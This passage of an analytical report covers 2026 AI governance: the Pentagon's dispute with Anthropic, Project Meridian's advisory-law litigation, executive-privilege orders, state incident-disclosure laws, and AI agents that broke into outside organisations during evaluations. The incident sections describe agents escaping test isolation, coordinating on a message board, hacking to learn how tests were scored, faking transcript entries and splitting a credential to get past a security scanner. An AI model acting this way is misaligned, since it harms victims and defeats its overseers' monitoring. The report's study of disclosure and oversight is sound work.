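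If the suit succeeds, the released records will probably reveal more about office work than about military operations. The Pentagon can withhold properly classified prompts under FOIA's national security exemption, and prompts for the uses Anthropic wanted to prohibit would most likely be among them. The released records could still show how carefully the people who set the rules for military AI follow those rules.

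### Who decides, and who would notice

The government argues first that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and Amodei accepts this. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A supplier that forbids a use Congress has allowed is replacing the legislature's judgement with its own. Thayer (2026), writing for a Trump-aligned think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over its lawful uses. The worry has some basis. According to PJ Media, the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

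Anthropic's lawyer replied in May that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs, as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That reply is less convincing once the military depends on the model. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and it was fighting a war at the time. But Amodei had offered to help with the transition, and Anthropic could not have switched Claude off in the meantime. The argument for military control is therefore a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk.

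The opposing argument is that classified use excludes the people most likely to recognise certain mistakes. Amodei told Michael that the two limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. An intelligence analyst may see a wrong answer as an isolated error, while a researcher who has seen the same pattern in tests would know it is likely to recur. Legality is not a complete safeguard either if officials interpret the law in secret and nobody outside knows enough to challenge them.

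But Anthropic was not providing this kind of check before the dispute, because it could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise to respect two limits. Other observers were also possible. Contractors and cloud companies work with the models, and inspectors general and cleared members of Congress can ask questions. Most of them know less than Anthropic about how Claude was trained, though, and the contractors depend on the Pentagon for business.

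A modest change would let a few cleared Anthropic engineers see the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, or just the number of high scores each month. The Pentagon would still decide how to use the model, and the engineers could ask about an unusual rise without reading every prompt. Officials might object that even a monthly count could reveal when an operation was under way. Delaying the data by some months would reduce that risk, but the engineers would learn of a failure later.

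## Advisers and Congress: Project Meridian and the Super Intelligence Force

The Pentagon refused to let Anthropic limit the military's use of AI, but it still wants technology executives' advice on what to develop and buy. Officials often cannot judge a new technology without asking the people who make it. Executives who serve as advisers give the government technical knowledge, but they may also learn about its plans early and tell their firms.

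Presidents took advice from people who could profit from it long before AI. In 1895, when the Treasury was short of gold, President Grover Cleveland invited the banker J.P. Morgan to the White House. Morgan suggested that the government buy gold at a fixed price and pay for it in bonds. He was among the people who best understood such a deal and were best placed to profit from it. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, cites this episode as one of many in which presidents relied on advisers outside the government.

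### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that deals with military technology in general, not just AI. According to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026), the study looks 10 to 20 years ahead and covers every domain from underground to space. It is meant to predict how battlefields will change, identify the weapons and technologies that American forces may need, and propose how to develop and test them. The findings are due on 28 January 2027 in a public report of up to 30 pages with classified annexes.

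Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, oversees the project. Hegseth named three co-directors: Elon Musk of SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, manages the daily work.

El Cronista reports that the panel has 21 members, 19 of them from the private sector, while an excerpt in Drudge Retort's *Lawsuit Says Pentagon's Warfare Panel Lacks Transparency* lists three directors and 19 others. The members include executives from Oracle and from companies that make autonomous ships and humanoid robots. SpaceX has won more than $8 billion in defence contracts in 2026, and Anduril holds about $25 billion, according to groups that oppose the project. SpaceX and Oracle are among the companies with agreements to put commercial AI models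 on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The full board first met on 1 October, the day after Hegseth's announcement. It has met at least twice, in private, and the Pentagon has not disclosed who attended or what they discussed. Outsiders could send MITRE their unclassified views until 12 November, and MITRE promised that taking part would give nobody an advantage in government purchasing.

Suppose the members learn in October that the Navy expects to need small robot ships that can work for months without a radio signal. A member whose company builds ships could start hiring engineers the next day. A competitor would read about the need in late January at the earliest, or never if it appears only in a classified annex.

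Nobody has shown that a member has used the project in this way. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, points out that Anduril won a $2 billion Navy contract within days of Hegseth's announcement. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because a contract that size normally takes far longer than a few days to arrange. There is also a good reason to invite people with a financial interest in weapons, since a panel without them might know little about what factories can build, or how soon.

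### The claim under the advisory committee law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) lets officials consult a panel of experts who have a stake in the matter, as long as the panel is open and balanced. On 2 November the watchdog groups Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight sued the Pentagon, Hegseth and Michael, alleging that Meridian ignores the act. MeriTalk and The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* describe the groups' main allegations.

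| What FACA requires | What the groups allege |
|---|---|
| A charter that defines the committee's purpose and structure | The Pentagon filed none |
| Consultation with the General Services Administration on whether the committee serves the public interest | The Pentagon did not consult it |
| A notice of the committee's creation in the Federal Register | The Pentagon published none |
| Advance notice of meetings, and open doors or a written reason for closing them | At least two closed meetings, with no notice and no written reason |
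| Public access to the committee's records | The Pentagon has published none |
| Fairly balanced membership | Most members have a financial interest in the recommendations, and the rest do not balance them |

Most of these allegations are easy to check because they concern whether a document, such as a charter or a Federal Register notice, exists. But balance is a matter of judgement. The groups argue that even the members without a financial interest fail to provide it, citing Gingrich, a close ally of President Trump.

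It is harder to say whether FACA applies to Meridian at all. The act covers groups that the government has established or utilized to get advice. In *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021), the D.C. Circuit revived a lawsuit alleging that a "Mar-a-Lago Council" had advised the department for nearly two years. The court held only that the claim was plausible. Meridian looks more like an official committee than that council did, since the defense secretary commissioned it in a memorandum and named its directors in a speech.

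In October, before the lawsuit, the Pentagon said that MITRE, not the co-leaders, was responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and that it applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. If a court accepts this account, it may treat Musk and the others as individuals whom a contractor consults, not as a committee, in which case FACA would probably not apply.

The government made a similar argument in 2025, when Public Citizen and others sued over the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Musk led. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*, the government argued that the plaintiffs had not identified a committee with a fixed membership that gave advice as a group, and that FACA gives private parties no right to sue. The Meridian plaintiffs are trying to avoid the second objection by suing under the Administrative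 Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions in court.

The public evidence on Meridian mostly favours the plaintiffs. The Pentagon described the 1 October gathering as the first meeting of the full board. MITRE announced that outside experts would "meet regularly to inform the development of strategic recommendations". That sounds like a group with a fixed membership, though the word "inform" could fit the Pentagon's argument that MITRE makes the recommendations.

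On 16 November the plaintiffs asked for a quick ruling on the whole case, and for an injunction to stop the Pentagon and MITRE from discarding records in the meantime. The Pentagon replied that it had already promised to keep them. But according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*, Judge Amy Berman Jackson thought the Pentagon was asking for trust without verification. On 23 November she ordered it to preserve the records.

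International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the order covers emails, text messages, invitations, drafts, recordings, notes and the views that outsiders sent in. Jackson was particularly concerned about documents at MITRE, because nobody had shown the court how long the contractor normally keeps them. She gave the Pentagon until 25 November to confirm that it had sent the order to its staff, the committee members and MITRE.

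Jackson did not decide whether FACA applies to Meridian or whether the Pentagon has broken it. Her order does not stop the meetings or give the public any records. If she rules after 28 January, Hegseth may already have the recommendations, so the plaintiffs have also asked her to bar the Pentagon from relying on them. Such a ruling could keep the advice out of official decisions, but the members would still know what they heard at the meetings.

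### Officers and officials

In June 2025, the Army commissioned four people from the technology industry as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. They advise the Army part-time and were allowed to keep their civilian careers.

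A commission gives an adviser duties that a member of an outside panel may not have. Military discipline applies to officers on duty, and a criminal law forbids them to take part in government matters that affect their own finances. But FACA exempts groups made up entirely of regular federal personnel, so the Army can argue that the public has no right to attend these officers' meetings with Army staff. Executives who serve as officers will also still know which problems the Army most wants to solve when they return to their companies, and the conflict-of-interest law cannot prevent that.

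The announced members of the Super Intelligence Force are all officials. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, announced the task force on 4 October. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Clayton as its leader. The other members it lists include Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force's job is to coordinate federal AI policy. Trump promised it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

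As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the spy agencies. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He can read classified tests of a new model, which helps him judge how dangerous it is. Most of the consumer and religious groups his task force consults cannot read those tests, so they will have to argue about the danger without the best evidence, while the AI companies will at least know their own results.

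Michael is on the task force and also oversees Meridian, so he can use what the weapons makers tell him when he helps set AI policy. That could make the policy better informed, but it could also give Meridian's members influence over rules for a technology that some of them sell.

Congress may have trouble finding out what outsiders told either body. In August the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that executive privilege, the president's power to keep certain information confidential, can cover his conversations with private advisers. To qualify, a communication must be confidential, concern an official presidential decision, and involve or reflect communications with the president or his direct advisers. No court has directly tested this view, but it guides the executive branch unless a court disagrees, according to CNN's *Trump DOJ formally stakes out bold claim that presidential advisers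 outside government* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force fits these conditions better than Meridian. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so the privilege might cover confidential advice it passes on to them from an AI executive. Meridian's recommendations go to Hegseth, and it is less clear that he counts as a direct adviser for this purpose. In another lawsuit, the administration has argued that even naming the people Trump consulted could discourage candid advice. It probably would discourage some, but without the names, outsiders can't check whether an adviser had a financial interest in the decision.

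### What members of Congress hear

Members of Congress have heard about frontier models in public and in private. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed at an open Senate hearing that the government license the most capable models. At another open hearing that July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that AI might help people make biological weapons within a few years. Defence and intelligence officials gave senators their first classified briefing on AI the same month, and technology executives met senators behind closed doors in September. Voters can compare only the public testimony with what happened later.

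General warnings like these are little help to members with specific decisions, such as whether to challenge the export order on Anthropic's models or extend legal protection for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. No committee has a legal right to be kept informed about frontier models, although a joint committee had such a right for nuclear work after 1946.

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and can start issuing subpoenas when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. In preparation, White House counsel Will Scharf told agencies on 16 November that their staff need approval from two White House offices before they "may agree to appear before any congressional committee", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Team Wants to Censor Officials' Testimony to Democrats*.

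Scharf called this an established process. But International Business Times UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas* notes that his memo sets no time limit for approval and doesn't explain what to do when a subpoena's deadline is near. An official who defies a lawful subpoena can be in contempt of Congress even if the White House told her to defy it. The rule may not cover former officials, so the people who left the top job at CAISI, the government's testing centre, in 2026 could be easier to question than the staff who still test models there.

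### The order to contractors

On 20 November Trump extended this control to private companies by signing Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). The order applies to tens of thousands of businesses, according to *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

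Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) sets out the order's terms. A contractor must immediately notify the White House and the agency it works for of any congressional request about its "communications or work with the executive branch", including requests that were already pending. If the White House or the agency decides that executive privilege protects a communication, the contractor must follow instructions to withhold it. Subcontractors have the same duties. Agencies must consider penalties for companies that disobey, such as ending their contracts or barring them from future ones.

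Representative Robert Garcia, who is likely to lead the House Oversight Committee in January, complained that contractors would need White House permission to comply with oversight. The order requires notice of every covered request, but it lets officials order withholding only where they claim privilege. In practice this may differ little from needing permission, because the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a document is privileged, and a cautious company may wait for months. The order also doesn't distinguish a subpoena from an informal question by a congressional aide.

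Whether an AI company must notify the White House before answering a congressional committee depends on whether the request concerns its work with the government. If a committee asked OpenAI how often an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, and OpenAI had run the tests for its own purposes, the request would not obviously concern that work, whereas a request for the emails in which officials cleared OpenAI's trusted partners clearly would. The White House has already withheld such emails in the FOIA suit over its review of AI models. FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, so a committee could ask the companies for their copies, but the companies would now have to notify the White House first.

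The administration's best argument is that a contractor may hold confidential government information without knowing which parts are privileged. Claiming privilege is of little use once the company has sent a document to Congress. FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* quotes the order's warning that agencies will otherwise be "chilled from sharing sensitive information with contractors". If the NSA stopped telling AI developers what its tests had found, the developers would find it harder to fix their models.

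This justifies giving the government a short time to object to particular documents, but not waiting without a deadline or withholding ordinary business records. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Coordinate with the White House* points out that a company's technical materials and internal messages do not become privileged just because it works on a federal programme. Most of a developer's own test results would therefore probably remain available to Congress, unless some other law protected them.

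Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". She also noted that whistleblower law covers people who disclose misconduct to Congress but does not stop the government from ending a company's contract because the company answered a committee. If the company withholds documents instead, it risks contempt of Congress.

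The order's effect will depend partly on guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which has no deadline for issuing it. Oracle may provide an early test. Its co-founder Larry Ellison is due to testify on 10 December about the health record system the company is building for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

Project Meridian could provide another. From 3 January a committee could ask MITRE for the notes of Meridian's meetings, and MITRE would have to notify the White House and the Pentagon. Hegseth is due to receive the recommendations on 28 January, perhaps before anyone has decided which notes are privileged. MITRE should at least still have the notes because of Judge Jackson's order.

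## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

A congressional committee can ask a company about an incident only if it knows the incident happened. In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The developers had not intended this, and they mostly decided for themselves when to tell the victims, the authorities and the public.

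### The timetable

The dates in the table come from the companies' posts, Australian government documents and news reports. "Unknown" means these sources give no date. The last column shows the number of days from the start of the intrusion until the developer told the victim.

| Developer and victim | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Notice to a government | Publication | Event to notice |
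|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after the victim had found the intrusion itself | By the victim, by 16 July; by OpenAI, unknown | By the victim, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim is a government agency) | By the prime minister, 24 September | 84 days |
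| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached on 30 July | Unknown | By Anthropic, 30 July | At least 88 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic: a fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | By Anthropic, 9 September | At least 182 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By Meta, by early September | Unknown |
| Google: three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

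The dates usually given for the Medicare case, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart, but the first is an American date. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days when counted in Australian dates. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) put the breach on 18 July, which would make the delay a month shorter, but documents that the government tabled in parliament in November confirm the June date.

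A long delay before disclosure can mean that the developer did not notice the intrusion, or that it noticed and said nothing. Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover the earliest of its first three cases, then three days to contact the victims. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it.

The rows for Meta and Google contain too little information to compare with the others. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions only in passing that Meta had reported a smaller case of rogue agents.

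### Hugging Face publishes first

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. The team also saw an agent using a message board, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). An alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

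Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but that the company did not know which model was responsible. The company had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines.

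OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the next few days. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about an evaluation, but staff saw no connection with the break-in. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again.

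Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned that it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. Each company had part of the evidence, and within a day of comparing it they knew that OpenAI was responsible for the break-in.

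OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's post. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear at that point whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to the police, although its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

The first account was incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were pressing for more detail and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test, but outside reviewers later concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. Publishing early still probably did more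 good than harm, because the correction came within weeks and other developers had a reason to search their own records in the meantime.

### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI gave access to three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and how they behave, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms of their access. It was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

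The agreement the parties reached on 29 July listed seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices for two days at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and valued that use at about $400,000.

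The reviewers received a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. For the first two visits, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample over-represents agents that attacked, and the reviewers could learn little from it about how many agents saw the plan and did not take part. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, for any agent that had used the board during the attack period, and the reviewers received nearly 1,200 transcripts. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

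They worked out from these records that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Indian Express quotes Cotra as saying that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that it understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the only independent account would probably have been wrong on important points.

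The transcripts were often millions of words long, so the reviewers had to rely on AI to read them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk found it "very credulous" and easily swayed by the agents' own reasoning. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained entries that the agents had faked. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others.

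The reviewers could not question the unreleased model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI had locked it away and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Nor could they search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and accept what they got. The agreement also excluded several subjects:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
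- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs would be enough
- what the agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July

The day before the agreement, METR had proposed much broader terms for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data.

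Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the review had missed arguably the most important part of the incident, the agents' extensive compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's report covers that compromise and the weeks before the attack, but METR did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers can therefore compare two accounts of the week of the attack but have only OpenAI's account of the rest.

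OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, except where its report notes otherwise, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it also admitted in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. Evaluators embedded permanently in a company would depend less on being invited back, though they might grow close to the company in other ways.

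### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began its review two days later, on 23 July, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in a total of six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests.

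In the most serious case, Claude extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not name the victims, and it planned to publish only one transcript at first, lightly redacted, to protect them. It also began arranging a review by METR.

While compiling material for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, according to SecurityWeek. One of them recorded another case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced the case on 9 September. Reuters reported that the company had notified everyone affected but gave few details. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

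The fourth case is a good reason to be careful with the others. Anthropic had searched promptly and in good faith and published what it found, but its count was still too low.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also searched its past test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It found that in June an agent researching medical spending had got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government and OpenAI said the agent retrieved statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no personal records.

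Australians learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York after speaking to Sam Altman. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, partly, he thought, because the situation was new. He said the company had since learned that "it is better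 to inform, even with partial information".

According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He admitted that OpenAI's agents had obtained data, some of it not public, from at least five federal and state government websites. Worldwide, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents with misaligned agents, meaning agents that act in ways their users did not intend. He said OpenAI was still going through about 50 petabytes of data and would welcome a legal duty to report.

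Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled on 23 November, add the government's side of the story. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed a report of a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects tips from the public. The mailbox is a normal place to report a flaw, but OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had exploited one. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours.

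The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. It rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, the agency's security chief replied that it had not, because it had concentrated on checking and repairing the system. The adviser suggested contacting the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

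Officials also worried about losing control of the news. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be next. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. The government was therefore partly responsible for the two-week delay between the email and the announcement. It had some reason to wait, since officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

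### Reasons to wait

Companies often give uncertainty as a reason for delaying disclosure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible, and it found out by talking to Hugging Face. If they had waited for certainty, each company would have had only half of the evidence. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, OpenAI had already found its agent in its own records. It was unsure about the details, which Services Australia could have helped clarify by checking the server's logs.

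An unrepaired flaw is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the owner. The Medicare portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach. Kwon told the hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so another intruder could well have got in the same way. Anthropic handled this better by telling the victims first and publishing three days later without naming them.

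Some early notices will be false alarms, and Services Australia needed five days to confirm a real one. If OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about every suspicious line in its records, many would have wasted time and might have ignored the next warning. That risk could justify checking for a few days before sending notices, but it would hardly justify waiting a month.

In September OpenAI gave itself six business days to publish incidents that are ready to disclose and twelve to publish those that need a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the twelve-day deadline would have fallen on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But OpenAI decides which incidents need a longer investigation.

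Australia is considering whether OpenAI broke the law, and probably would not have known about the breach if OpenAI had kept quiet. Punishing a company for what it reports could lead developers to search their records less thoroughly, for fear of prosecution. A legal reporting deadline that runs from the date of discovery would not prevent this unless the law also required developers to search.

Anthropic volunteered its four cases, and no victim is known to have noticed any of them before the disclosure. OpenAI also volunteered its part in the Hugging Face attack, though the victim already had the name of an OpenAI server and might soon have worked out that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to the agency, but confirmed it publicly only after the prime minister announced it. The press has mainly reported the scale of the problem, as when Mills reported that tens of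 thousands of episodes were under investigation.

Without the dates, it is impossible to tell whether Google told its three victims before reporters asked. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, believes the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, but The Indian Express quotes him as saying, "I can't know for sure because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary".

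## Laws that require AI developers to disclose

Subramanyam was describing federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, and the European Union's AI Act also requires this. Developers have to inform an official body, which keeps most of what it learns confidential.

The three state laws all define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about 320 times as many as GPT-3's. They place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state columns in the table are based on the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB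 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, safety frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What developers report | "Critical safety incidents" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incidents" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
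| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York | "Without undue delay" |
| Risk from internal use | Summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | As in New York | Lawyers dispute how far the act applies |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, report at each release, yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | The same, with incident data from 2028 | The same, with incident data from 2029, and a redacted audit | Summary of training data |
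| Who checks | The office reviews incident reports | The office reviews incident reports | Officials review incident reports, and an outside auditor checks compliance | The AI Office, which can test models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of yearly sales |

For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty is about 0.2% of that revenue. All three states also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

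### Which incidents count

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It also covers theft of weights or loss of control if either causes death or injury. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

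If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not count either. Neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour reporting deadline would have applied to the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI had documented that breach by 12 August, and a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired two weeks before it told the agency. The incident in which an OpenAI model split a login credential in two to get past a security scanner comes closer to the definition. But the developer first decides whether such a trick shows a higher catastrophic risk, and if it decides that it doesn't, officials receive no report to question.

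None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim, though other laws on data breaches may.

### How a risk summary travels under SB 53

Suppose a developer starts using a new model for its own programming in March 2027 and puts it on sale in September. Its published safety framework must already describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer assesses the model and, on the default schedule, sends a summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services by June. The act does not specify which test results the summary must contain.

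Only office staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries of internal risk. The act requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries, and it gives the office no express power to demand the tests behind them. The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. New York's law lets officials share both.

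Californians have no right to see the summary under the state's public records law, and the state's yearly report covers only incidents. They can first read about this model's risks in September, when the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years.

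Under SB 53, a developer that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a report on it. Early access for selected customers counts as a release unless they get the model mainly to evaluate or develop it. A programme like Project Glasswing, whose members used Anthropic's model to repair their own systems, would therefore seem to require a public report.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which offers some protection against a summary that hides bad results. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The attorney general would also need some way to find out what the summary left out.

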